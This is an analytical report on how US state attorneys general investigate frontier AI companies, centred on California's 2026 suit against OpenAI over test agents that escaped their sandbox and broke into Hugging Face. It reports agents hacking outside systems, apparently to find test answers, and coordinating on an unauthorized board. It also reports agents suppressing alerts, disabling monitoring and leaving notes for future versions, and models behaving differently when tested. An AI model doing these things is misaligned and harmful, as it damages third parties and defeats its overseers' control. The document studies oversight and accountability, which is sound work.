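On 13 November 2025, North Carolina's Democratic attorney general, Jeff Jackson, and Utah's Republican attorney general, Derek Brown, announced an AI task force with OpenAI, Microsoft and the Attorney General Alliance. Crowell & Moring's *Bipartisan State Attorneys General and Industry Leaders Launch National Task Force* (2025) describes the Alliance as a bipartisan nonprofit through which attorneys general discuss policy and enforcement.

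The task force is meant to keep attorneys general informed about AI, develop "basic safeguards" for the industry, and provide a standing forum for coordination, according to Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force*. It focuses particularly on child safety. Particle.news' *Utah, North Carolina AGs Launch Bipartisan AI Task Force* reports that the safeguards will be voluntary.

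One objection to the task force is that it creates a conflict of interest. Attorneys general may have to investigate OpenAI and Microsoft, and the task force lets both companies help develop the standards officials might later use to judge them. The companies know far more about their systems than most state lawyers do, so they could steer the discussion toward safeguards they already have. If a state later sued one of them, the company could also point out that it had followed the safeguards it developed with attorneys general.

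The organizers do not appear to have answered this objection in detail. They justify working with companies by citing urgency. "Congress hasn't put basic protections in place, and we can't wait," Jackson said in the announcement from the Utah Attorney General. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorneys General Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown Launch Nationwide Bipartisan AI Task Force* (2025) also presented the companies as partners in identifying new problems. Attorneys general do need to hear from the people who build the models, and voluntary safeguards may arrive sooner than a new law.

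The coalition subpoenaed OpenAI seven months later, so membership has not protected the company from investigation. Still, the task force is a poor source of advice for a case against one of its members. An office could use it to learn how a technology generally works, then ask someone independent whether a particular company's explanation is true.

### Evaluators who already work inside AI companies

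Some outside evaluators now see evidence that no attorney general's office is known to have examined. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving a six-member METR team "employee-like access" to its internal systems. The team uses company equipment and works in Anthropic's offices (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

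OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table compares their work with METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Terms or limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from models and from AI-assisted research | Publishes reports, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a preliminary agreement to test its monitoring too | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
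| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior | Six weeks, and OpenAI approves the staff |

Evaluators working inside companies can examine risks that tests of a finished model can miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's monitoring and on how staff respond to warnings, and an outsider cannot measure either by prompting the model.

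The OpenAI assessors have much less access than the company's employees. Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its pilot does not provide that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance.

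OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). These terms are reasonable for a first trial, but a state investigator could not accept them, because a company under investigation should not choose the witnesses.

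### Can an attorney general get the evaluators' findings?

Any office can read the published reports for free, but they may omit the most useful evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers move faster.

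A British parliamentary committee then asked about the redactions. On 4 December, Anthropic refused to provide the full report or the missing information. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote to the committee's chair, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

A state attorney general could use an investigative subpoena instead of a letter. If the full report was relevant to a possible breach of California law, the office could demand the report and its underlying data from Anthropic. A non-disclosure agreement does not normally excuse anyone from obeying a valid subpoena, though a company can ask a court to protect trade secrets. The office would probably have to keep the material confidential.

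California may also be able to get Transluce's findings through its authority over charities. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit, so the state's lawyers could demand the report and ask what the committee did after reading it. No state appears to have publicly tried this.

Demanding records directly from evaluators could lead companies to share less with them, since companies grant this access voluntarily and might not want every note to go to a prosecutor. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a British government AI institute. An office would usually do better to subpoena the company first and turn to the evaluator only if records were missing or the company's account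 seemed unreliable.

### Can it rely on them?

Findings from outside reviews can be very good leads. METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An attorney general could ask what Anthropic had promised to do at that threshold and who decided that the models had not reached it.

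METR's work also drew attention to a difference between two versions of the risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company put its best estimate just below two in the private version but added that it was plausible the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A lawyer without technical training could ask why the public version left out this doubt, though the omission doesn't prove deception, because both versions put the best estimate below two.

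In court, a published report has less value. The company could object that it is hearsay, a statement from someone who is not there to answer questions. The state would normally need to have the evaluator testify or hire its own expert to examine the same data. Some conclusions may also rest on conversations that the evaluator cannot describe. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the limits on its work. But Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, as Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) explains.

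According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix what they find before they publish. This makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use, but an attorney general who waits for the public report may not learn of a danger until the company has dealt with it. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

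Critics question whether the evaluators are independent enough to rely on. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, has close social ties to AI company staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges the social ties. The point about authority is hard to dispute, since an evaluator that finds a serious danger can publish a warning but cannot stop a release.

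METR has still published findings that were awkward for Anthropic, which is some evidence of independence. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Goodfire looks closer to an ordinary contractor. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. An attorney general should judge each evaluator separately and treat a finding against an AI company as stronger evidence than a finding in its favor, because an evaluator with friendly ties to the company has less reason to exaggerate its faults.

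### Do earlier technical cases offer a model?

State lawyers have won cases about complicated products for decades without becoming scientists. They hired experts on the product, as California did in the pelvic mesh case, and used subpoenas to learn what the company knew. States reached settlements worth tens of billions of dollars with opioid companies in litigation that drew on medical experts and sales records.

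Tobacco litigation is probably the best example of how useful internal documents can be. Minnesota sued the major cigarette companies in 1994 with the help of a private law firm. By the time the companies settled in 1998, the case had produced millions of pages of their internal records. The state could use these records to show how the companies' private knowledge differed from their public statements, without having to discover for itself that smoking was dangerous.

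An AI model may behave better when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. In research published in 2014, engineers at West Virginia University drove the cars with portable equipment and found far more pollution on the road than in laboratory tests. California's air regulator investigated, and in 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to detect tests and reduce emissions during them. An AI model may behave this way without being designed to, so an attorney general's office would have a harder time proving that the company intended it.

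Frontier AI differs from these products in several ways, though some of the differences matter less than they seem to.

Few people can test frontier models for deception or bioweapons risk, whereas thousands of surgeons could have explained the harm from mesh. METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire all now have agreements with OpenAI, so a state suing OpenAI would have to find other experts or deal with the conflict of interest. But many cases do not need such rare skills. An experienced computer forensics team could reconstruct much of the Hugging Face attack from logs, and a statistician could have checked Pieces Technologies' error rate.

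OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and by June METR had published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. An expert who studied the first model would have had to learn about a new one before most lawsuits reached a judge. This matters less when a case concerns a past statement or decision, because the facts are fixed. The office still needs to make the company preserve the old model, since SB 53's record-keeping duty does not clearly cover the model itself. An order about future safety is harder to write, because new methods may make its technical terms useless within months.

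Nobody outside an AI company can test a model that the company uses only internally, so the company's records may be the only evidence. If the company ran a poor test, the state may have no good test to compare it with. Tobacco companies also kept their most important documents secret until subpoenas eventually forced them to release them, but independent scientists could still buy cigarettes and study smokers. Similarly, the West Virginia engineers could test a car without Volkswagen's permission.

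The lack of agreed scientific methods may be a bigger obstacle than any of these. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI systems might undermine human control, whereas doctors could count injured patients and engineers could measure exhaust against a legal limit. Two honest experts could examine the same tests and reach opposite conclusions, and a judge can exclude an expert's opinion if the method behind it is too speculative. A state could therefore copy the tobacco cases much more easily when accusing a company of hiding what it knew than when proving that a model could cause a catastrophe.

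## California's investigation of OpenAI from first notice to lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after AI agents from one of the company's tests broke into Hugging Face. The case is the fullest test so far of an attorney general's office on frontier AI. The office had enough lawyers to sue within seven weeks of its late-September subpoena. It had much more trouble getting information from OpenAI, and most of what it knew about the attack came from OpenAI, Hugging Face, outside researchers and journalists.

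### The July attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could hack. It ran them as agents, software that uses a model to carry out tasks with little human direction, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

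Hugging Face on its own detected the intrusion and shut it down, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to the test. The agents accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents also got into systems elsewhere, including those of a customer of the cloud computing company Modal Labs.

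The attack was much larger than it first appeared. METR found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board (Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026)). The Examiner reports that the attack lasted six days, while California says it lasted about two and a half. The longer figure may include failed attempts.

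OpenAI had several warnings, the first in May, when agents used an internal software service to communicate with one another in unexpected ways, according to its technical report. The alert that staff set aside on 27 June came from a monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and agents caused an outage of the same internal service in early July.

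### What the states knew at each step

No attorney general is known to have discovered anything about the attack before the companies, researchers or journalists did. The table shows where the main information came from.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What the states could learn | Who found it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent | That an attack had happened, but not whose agent it was | Hugging Face |
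| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | Which company and models were involved | OpenAI, after Hugging Face's discovery |
| Late July | Both companies publish more, and the press investigates | That OpenAI had missed the attack for days, and that there had been earlier warning signs | Hugging Face, OpenAI and journalists |
| 3 August | 15 attorneys general write to OpenAI | Nothing new | – |
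| 24 August | Alabama announces a subpoena | Nothing new in public | – |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish reports | The number of agents and the June alert | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research |
| Early September | California announces a formal investigation | Nothing new in public | – |
| 30 September | California serves a subpoena | Nothing new in public | – |
| 16 November | California sues | That OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times | OpenAI, which told the California office |

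For the first few days, the attorneys general did not know which company to question. OpenAI then came forward, but on 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions about it the day before.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, did not give the state earlier notice. KQED reports that the law requires developers to report an incident only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

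Nobody is known to have died or been hurt, and there is no sign that the damage came near the Act's $1 billion threshold.

SB 53's rule on models that deceive their developers applies even if nobody is hurt, but it excludes tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so a state lawyer could argue that the exclusion did not apply to agents that deceived OpenAI during the test. The office would still have to prove that the agents deceived the company, rather than escaped unnoticed, and that their behavior revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Both points would need technical evidence, and no court appears to have considered them.

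A report about Hugging Face might not have helped much anyway. If OpenAI discovered its role on 21 July, the day it told the public, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 5 August. By then both companies had published accounts of the attack and 15 attorneys general had written to OpenAI. The report would also have gone to the Office of Emergency Services, not the attorney general.

The gap matters more for incidents that nobody outside the company noticed. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of the more than 80 losses of control, leaving at least 53 unknown to the public. Without a reporting duty, the office could learn about those only by asking. Other developers may have had similar incidents. At the time of the attack, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment, but KQED points out that the lack of disclosures from Google DeepMind,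 Meta and xAI does not prove that their models had never escaped.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered it strong. He said he had worked hard with the governor on a meaningful bill that the governor would sign, but that the work was not finished.

A wider reporting duty would need careful wording because developers run many tests to see how models misbehave, and a duty to report every failure could send a small office more reports than it could review. A rule that covered only agents reaching another company's systems, or the open internet without permission, would have applied to the July attack and produced far fewer reports.

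### The letter from 15 attorneys general

The states' first public action was a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dated 3 August. Iowa's attorney general led the group, which also included the attorneys general of Alabama, Florida, Pennsylvania, Texas and Utah (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). California's attorney general did not sign the letter.

The attorneys general took their facts from "public reporting", with links to Reuters, the BBC, a technology news site and posts by the two companies. They described a single agent, in line with public accounts at the time, which described one or two. More than three weeks later, METR found that about 700 had taken part. An office that depends on published accounts will repeat their errors until someone with access to the logs corrects them.

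The most useful part of the letter was a list of 11 kinds of material for OpenAI to preserve. It covered earlier intrusions by OpenAI's models, staff concerns about safeguards, and notes that an agent had apparently left for future versions of itself. The lawyers turned details from news stories into specific demands, which an office can do without a technologist. The letter also warned that failure to preserve evidence could lead to court sanctions. Without such a request, a company may not keep test logs for long.

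The group also asked for all materials relating to the unreleased model involved in the attack, but did not expressly ask OpenAI to keep a working copy. Experts may need one if the parties later disagree about what the model could do.

The attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop testing its models' advanced hacking skills until it could show that the testing was safe. Only a court could have forced the company to comply. Stopping all of these tests would have deprived OpenAI of results it uses to choose its safeguards. Offices without technical advice might struggle to say which tests should stop and which conditions would make the others safe.

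### Alabama's subpoena

Alabama followed the letter with a subpoena, which its attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced on 24 August. The investigation concerned the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws, according to his office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

In its subpoena, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) defined the attack as everything OpenAI and Hugging Face had described in certain publications, along with all related events, rather than describing it in the state's own words. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern* adds that the state specified OpenAI's post as it stood on 6 August and Hugging Face's report as it stood on 19 August. OpenAI therefore could not easily object that the state had misunderstood the attack, or narrow the demand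 by editing its post.

Alabama also asked for the names of OpenAI staff who had raised safety concerns. Those people could point investigators to warnings that were never included in a formal report. But some might be less willing to speak up in future if they expected their names to go to a prosecutor, even though the coalition's letter had demanded that OpenAI not retaliate against whistleblowers.

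OpenAI replied publicly that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would share a technical report with the relevant authorities. There appears to be no public account of what it gave Alabama, and Alabama does not appear to have sued over the attack.

### The researchers who got inside

On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood had worked on OpenAI's premises over six days. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR said that, apart from exceptions it noted, OpenAI had made no redactions important to METR's conclusions.

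The states received this work for free, and it helped them understand the attack much better. But OpenAI chose what the researchers studied. Fortune (2026) reports that the company asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, while METR says it mostly studied that period. The analysis is therefore strongest on the attack, which OpenAI admits took place. It is less useful for showing whether managers should have acted on the warnings in May and June, which is probably harder to prove and more important to a lawsuit.

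OpenAI had also worked with the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models did, according to OpenAI (2026). The researchers and consultants who knew most about the attack had therefore already worked with OpenAI when California opened its formal investigation. They could still be witnesses, subject to any confidentiality terms.

### California's inquiry and subpoenas

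Bonta announced the formal investigation in early September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relayed a Politico report. The office already had regular contact with OpenAI through the 2025 memorandum. It has not said publicly what it learned from that contact or whether it asked about the attack before September.

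In late September, before the state filed its lawsuit, a public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in a California court. It argued that the company had "straightforwardly violated California law" by failing to rein in hundreds of agents that it knew were out of control (Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The nonprofit could not issue investigative subpoenas, but had found enough public information to file a case similar to the state's.

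Bonta's office served its subpoena on 30 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and five weeks after Alabama announced its own. The office may have first asked for information informally, or it may have waited for the August reports so that it could write better questions. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes an investigation of "incidents" in the plural, so by then the inquiry had grown beyond Hugging Face.

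OpenAI acknowledged in its dealings with the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This was the most important new fact, and the state obtained it without doing technical work of its own. No outside researcher had published the number.

The investigation could not get much further. In the complaint, the California Attorney General says OpenAI answered the office's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described some incidents only in general terms. At a press conference, Bonta said the company had not provided the details his investigators requested to evaluate the 80 incidents, according to Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026), which quotes CNBC.

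The count is hard to interpret without those details. An agent that briefly reached a public website and a group of agents that broke into a hospital database might each count as one loss of control. Bonta said the 80 incidents involved access to outside networks and websites, but the complaint's opening pages refer only to lost control during testing. To compare the incidents, investigators would need the logs, OpenAI's severity ratings, and its reasons for leaving most of the incidents out of its public reports.

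The office could have asked a court to enforce its subpoena, but there appears to be no public record that it did. It sued 47 days after serving the September demand, which gave it stronger tools for gathering evidence. In a lawsuit, both sides must answer requests for evidence under a judge's supervision, and the state can question witnesses about a much wider range of issues. California's rules also let a party ask to inspect, test or sample an opponent's electronic information. This might let state experts examine a model, which the investigative subpoena power does not clearly allow, though OpenAI would almost certainly object.

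The disadvantage is that the office had to write its allegations before seeing most of the evidence. If OpenAI's internal records show that staff had good reasons for continuing the tests, some of those allegations may turn out to be wrong.

### The complaint

The 31-page complaint lists eight lawyers under Bonta: a senior assistant attorney general, two supervising deputies and five deputies. The defendants are the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company, OpenAI Group PBC. The state is suing under the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance provisions.

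California alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state says OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant monitoring, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped. The state also lists other targets of OpenAI's agents, including foreign government databases that held sensitive health information.

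The two claims call for different kinds of proof.

Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can argue that OpenAI's safety statements were likely to deceive people. Lawyers can compare those statements with the company's alerts, messages and test records. If OpenAI told the public it constantly monitored its tests, but its logs show that nobody watched them for days, the state may not need an expert to explain the contradiction.

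A **public nuisance** is an interference with rights that a community or a substantial number of people share. One company's loss of five datasets does not obviously qualify, so California relies heavily on the danger of future attacks. The state is concerned about power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospitals and financial institutions (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). To prove that danger, the attorney general's office would probably need experts on what the models can do and how well OpenAI can now contain them.

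The complaint's first page names two laws, but SB 53 is not one of them, and the opening account of the case does not mention it or the 2025 memorandum. SB 53 could still play a part, because violations of other laws can support an Unfair Competition claim. One allegation, that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", closely resembles a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a published safety framework. But OpenAI's framework for SB 53 covers internal use in only some cases, while consumer law lets the state rely on anything OpenAI told the public.

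The opening account draws on OpenAI's admissions to the office, the company's statements and the known facts of the attack. It also cites no technical analysis by the state. Other passages likewise use OpenAI's research. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state cites the company's October disclosure that agents in use inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. According to the article, the state also cites a later OpenAI report that found models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable.

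California wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, return money the company improperly obtained, and take away profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would come to only $400,000:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

The total could be far higher if the judge instead counted misleading statements and how often people saw them, as the trial judge did in the pelvic mesh case. The office would then need data on who visited OpenAI's safety pages, and a data analyst could process that data.

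A court order would have to be specific to be useful. It might set out how OpenAI must isolate its tests, who must monitor them, and which alerts must bring them to a stop. State lawyers would need technical help to draft those terms and later check that OpenAI was following them.

### OpenAI's reply

All the major AI labs have identified the same problem, according to Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, who objected that California seemed to be targeting only one of them. Pusateri also said the company had worked extensively and transparently since July to understand the problem, and had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

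Some evidence supports the first point. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos model also broke out of an isolated system after a researcher challenged it to do so, and then went further than the researcher had asked. If even careful developers cannot yet contain their models reliably, OpenAI can argue that it did not act unreasonably, which would help most against the nuisance claim. The argument is weaker against the deception claim, because a company can face the same problem as its competitors and still mislead the public about how well it is handling that problem.

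OpenAI published a detailed report, gave independent researchers access, and says it has strengthened its safeguards. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) lists measures that OpenAI announced in August, including more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access, and more computing power for monitoring the models' written reasoning. The court will probably need expert evidence on some questions, including whether these measures are enough.

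California says OpenAI "thwarted" its investigation, while OpenAI says it will continue to share information. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can hold many meetings with an office and still refuse to hand over its logs. The 47 days may have been too short for a full answer to the September subpoena, since large companies often take months to produce internal records. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI's answers were adequate.

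The lawsuit could also discourage openness. The state built part of its case from reports that OpenAI chose to publish, so another developer's lawyers might decide it is safer to publish less. But the complaint is also about what OpenAI left out, since the company had made public only about a third of the incidents it later acknowledged.

### Since the filing

Little has happened in public since California sued. In his 22 November newsletter, Bonta wrote that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags" and put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court appears to have ruled yet. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's first formal answer may not come until mid-December or later.

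The office will probably need evidence from Hugging Face, which has its own records of the attack. Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI uses, bought Hugging Face for roughly $13 billion in September. Hugging Face's staff may now be less eager to help a case against one of Nvidia's customers, but a subpoena could still require them to testify.

### Which kind of capacity was short?

The office's biggest obstacle was limited access to evidence. Three outside researchers spent six days inside OpenAI and examined the agents' messages and reasoning. The attorney general can legally compel evidence, but he says his office received mostly public or redacted material. OpenAI had invited the researchers and helped set the limits of their work, but it had good reason to be cautious with an office that might sue. The state could force OpenAI to hand over more only by going to court, which is slow.

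The office was also lucky that the intrusion hit Hugging Face, a technology company with staff who could detect it, analyze it and publish what they found. If the agents had broken into a small business that never noticed or that blamed an ordinary criminal, the state might have had nothing to investigate.

It is less clear whether the office lacked technical skill. Its lawyers could write a complaint without reconstructing the attack because OpenAI had admitted it and METR had analyzed it. The office may also have technologists who worked on the case out of public view. More skill might have helped it get more information, since a technologist can request specific logs and alerts, and such requests are harder to answer with a blog post. Skill will matter more once OpenAI's engineers testify and the state has to show which safeguards would have worked.

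A shortage of lawyers did not stop California from suing OpenAI quickly. By comparison, it sued Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh almost four years after the two agreed to pause the time limits for suing. But eight lawyers is four times as many as Virginia has for all its privacy cases. California's lawyers presumably have less time for other companies while the OpenAI case continues, and OpenAI can hire as many lawyers as it wants.

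Cost did not prevent the lawsuit either, but it could limit what the state can prove. The department budgets roughly $250,000 a year for a position, so all eight lawyers working full-time on the case would cost about $2 million a year, nearly as much as the entire SB 53 request. Technical experts would add to the cost. If the state obtained the 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and an expert spent one minute on each, the review would take about 1,170 hours. At the department's estimated rates, that would cost at least $580,000, more than twice the $250,000 it requested for SB 53 consultants. The office could save money by using software to sort the material and paying an expert to read only the most important items, but it would first have to get the material from OpenAI.

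## How limited capacity affects which AI commitments are enforced

Attorneys general have acted against frontier AI companies mostly over harm the public can see, such as a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm. No office appears to have brought a case under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, or to have sued over a danger its own staff found by testing a model.

A shortage of technical staff may partly explain which AI commitments state attorneys general enforce. An office that can't test models will probably prefer to enforce commitments whose breach shows up in company records or in injuries to people, and leave the rest alone. If so, a company is much more likely to be sued for breaking a promise to check children's ages than for overstating how well its model resists skilled attackers.

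### The main actions in 2025 and 2026

The table covers the main public actions against frontier developers. It leaves out cases against smaller chatbot makers and any investigation that an office has kept private.

| Action | Harm | Legal basis | Main evidence at the start | Technical work needed to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025: 44 attorneys general write to AI companies | Sexualized chatbot conversations with children | None, a warning | A leaked company policy | None |
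| September 2025: California and Delaware write to OpenAI | Deaths after chatbot use | Charity supervision and consumer law | News reports and private lawsuits | None |
| October 2025: California and Delaware settle the terms of OpenAI's restructuring | Loss of the nonprofit's control over safety | Charity law | Company documents | Financial advice only |
| December 2025: 42 attorneys general write to AI companies | Flattering or delusional chatbot answers | None, a warning | News reports and published conversations | None |
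| January 2026: California orders xAI to stop | Sexual images of real people | Laws on sexual images and unfair competition | Images that users had shared | Little |
| June 2026: Florida sues OpenAI | Harm to users, especially children | Consumer law, product liability and others | Published studies and conversations | Little |
| June 2026: a coalition subpoenas OpenAI | Harm to children and older users, misuse of health data | Unclear | Records that the states have requested | Depends on the subject |
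| August 2026: 15 attorneys general write to OpenAI, and Alabama subpoenas it | The attack on Hugging Face | Consumer law (Alabama) | Company posts and news reports | Little |
| October 2026: eight states sue OpenAI | Harm to children and other users | Consumer law | Chatbot answers and OpenAI's safety statements | Little |
| November 2026: California sues OpenAI | The attack on Hugging Face | Consumer law and public nuisance | OpenAI's admissions and published research | Little at first, much more at trial |
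| November 2026: Oregon sues OpenAI | Harm to children | Consumer law | Failures of parental consent and teen safeguards | Simple tests of the public product |

These actions fit the hypothesis fairly well. Eight of the eleven concern harm to chatbot users or to people depicted in sexual images, and no office had to measure a dangerous capability before it acted. Even after the Hugging Face attack, the states began with information that companies and journalists had published.

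Differences between offices are weaker evidence that capacity affects which commitments are enforced. California has one of the largest offices and brought the most technical case, while smaller states such as Idaho and Montana sued over chatbot conversations. But Alabama also investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Oregon chose a child-safety case even though it has hired a technologist.

In the October lawsuits, some states want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless someone can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). No agreed test for such alignment exists, so an office with few technical staff might be expected to avoid the argument. But the demand leaves most of the proof to OpenAI, which may be why a small office would risk making it. A judge would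 still need a standard to apply, and the states would have to help write one. Limited capacity may therefore restrict the evidence that offices start with more than the remedies they ask for.

### Letters and lawsuits about children

In August 2025, state attorneys general sent a letter to about a dozen companies, warning that they would hold them accountable for knowingly harming children. The letter followed the leak of a Meta policy that had allowed chatbots to hold romantic conversations with minors. Because Meta had put the policy in writing, nobody had to test a chatbot to find the problem.

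In early September, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about deaths that followed long conversations with ChatGPT. Both offices were still reviewing the company's restructuring, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to cooperate. Later that month, California's Rob Bonta said he had talked to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and felt "encouraged" by the company's actions, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). A letter and a conversation require almost no resources, but checking whether the new safeguards worked would have required many test conversations before and after the change.

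The December 2025 letter addressed that problem by asking 13 companies to let independent auditors examine their models and publish the results without company approval. But the letter had no legal force, so a company could ignore it unless a state was willing to sue.

Oregon's complaint against OpenAI shows how much an office can investigate with simple tests. The state alleges that OpenAI often fails to confirm that a parent has agreed to an underage user's account. It also alleges that users can easily bypass the safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens, a version that links a child's account to a parent's, and that this version did not alert parents when a child asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders (OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026)). An investigator could check all of this with a pair of linked accounts and a list of questions.

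### The xAI inquiry

California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter in January 2026, after users had its chatbot, Grok, make sexual images of real people without their consent. Some of the images may have shown children. The harm was public, and the attorney general's office needed no expert to understand it.

In an interview the next month, Bonta said that xAI had deflected responsibility and still allowed paying subscribers to generate some sexualized content, Reuters reported. xAI had announced in January that it would reject requests to edit real people into bikinis or similar clothing, and that it blocked such images in places where they are illegal. Bonta wanted confirmation that the conduct had stopped, but said that stopping would not excuse what xAI had already done.

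Investigators can use existing images to show what Grok did in the past. Confirming that xAI has fixed the problem is harder, because Grok might refuse one request and comply with the same request worded differently. Investigators could try hundreds of prompts from free and paid accounts, but they would need careful legal advice, since generating sexual images of children can itself be a crime. There appears to be no public outcome, so it is unclear whether California ran such tests.

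### No public case under SB 53

The closest thing to an SB 53 case is the allegation that OpenAI violated its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. California has announced no action in the ten months since, which fits poorly with the capacity hypothesis. Much of the evidence was already in OpenAI's system card, so an office that prefers breaches it can show from documents should have been inclined to pursue this one.

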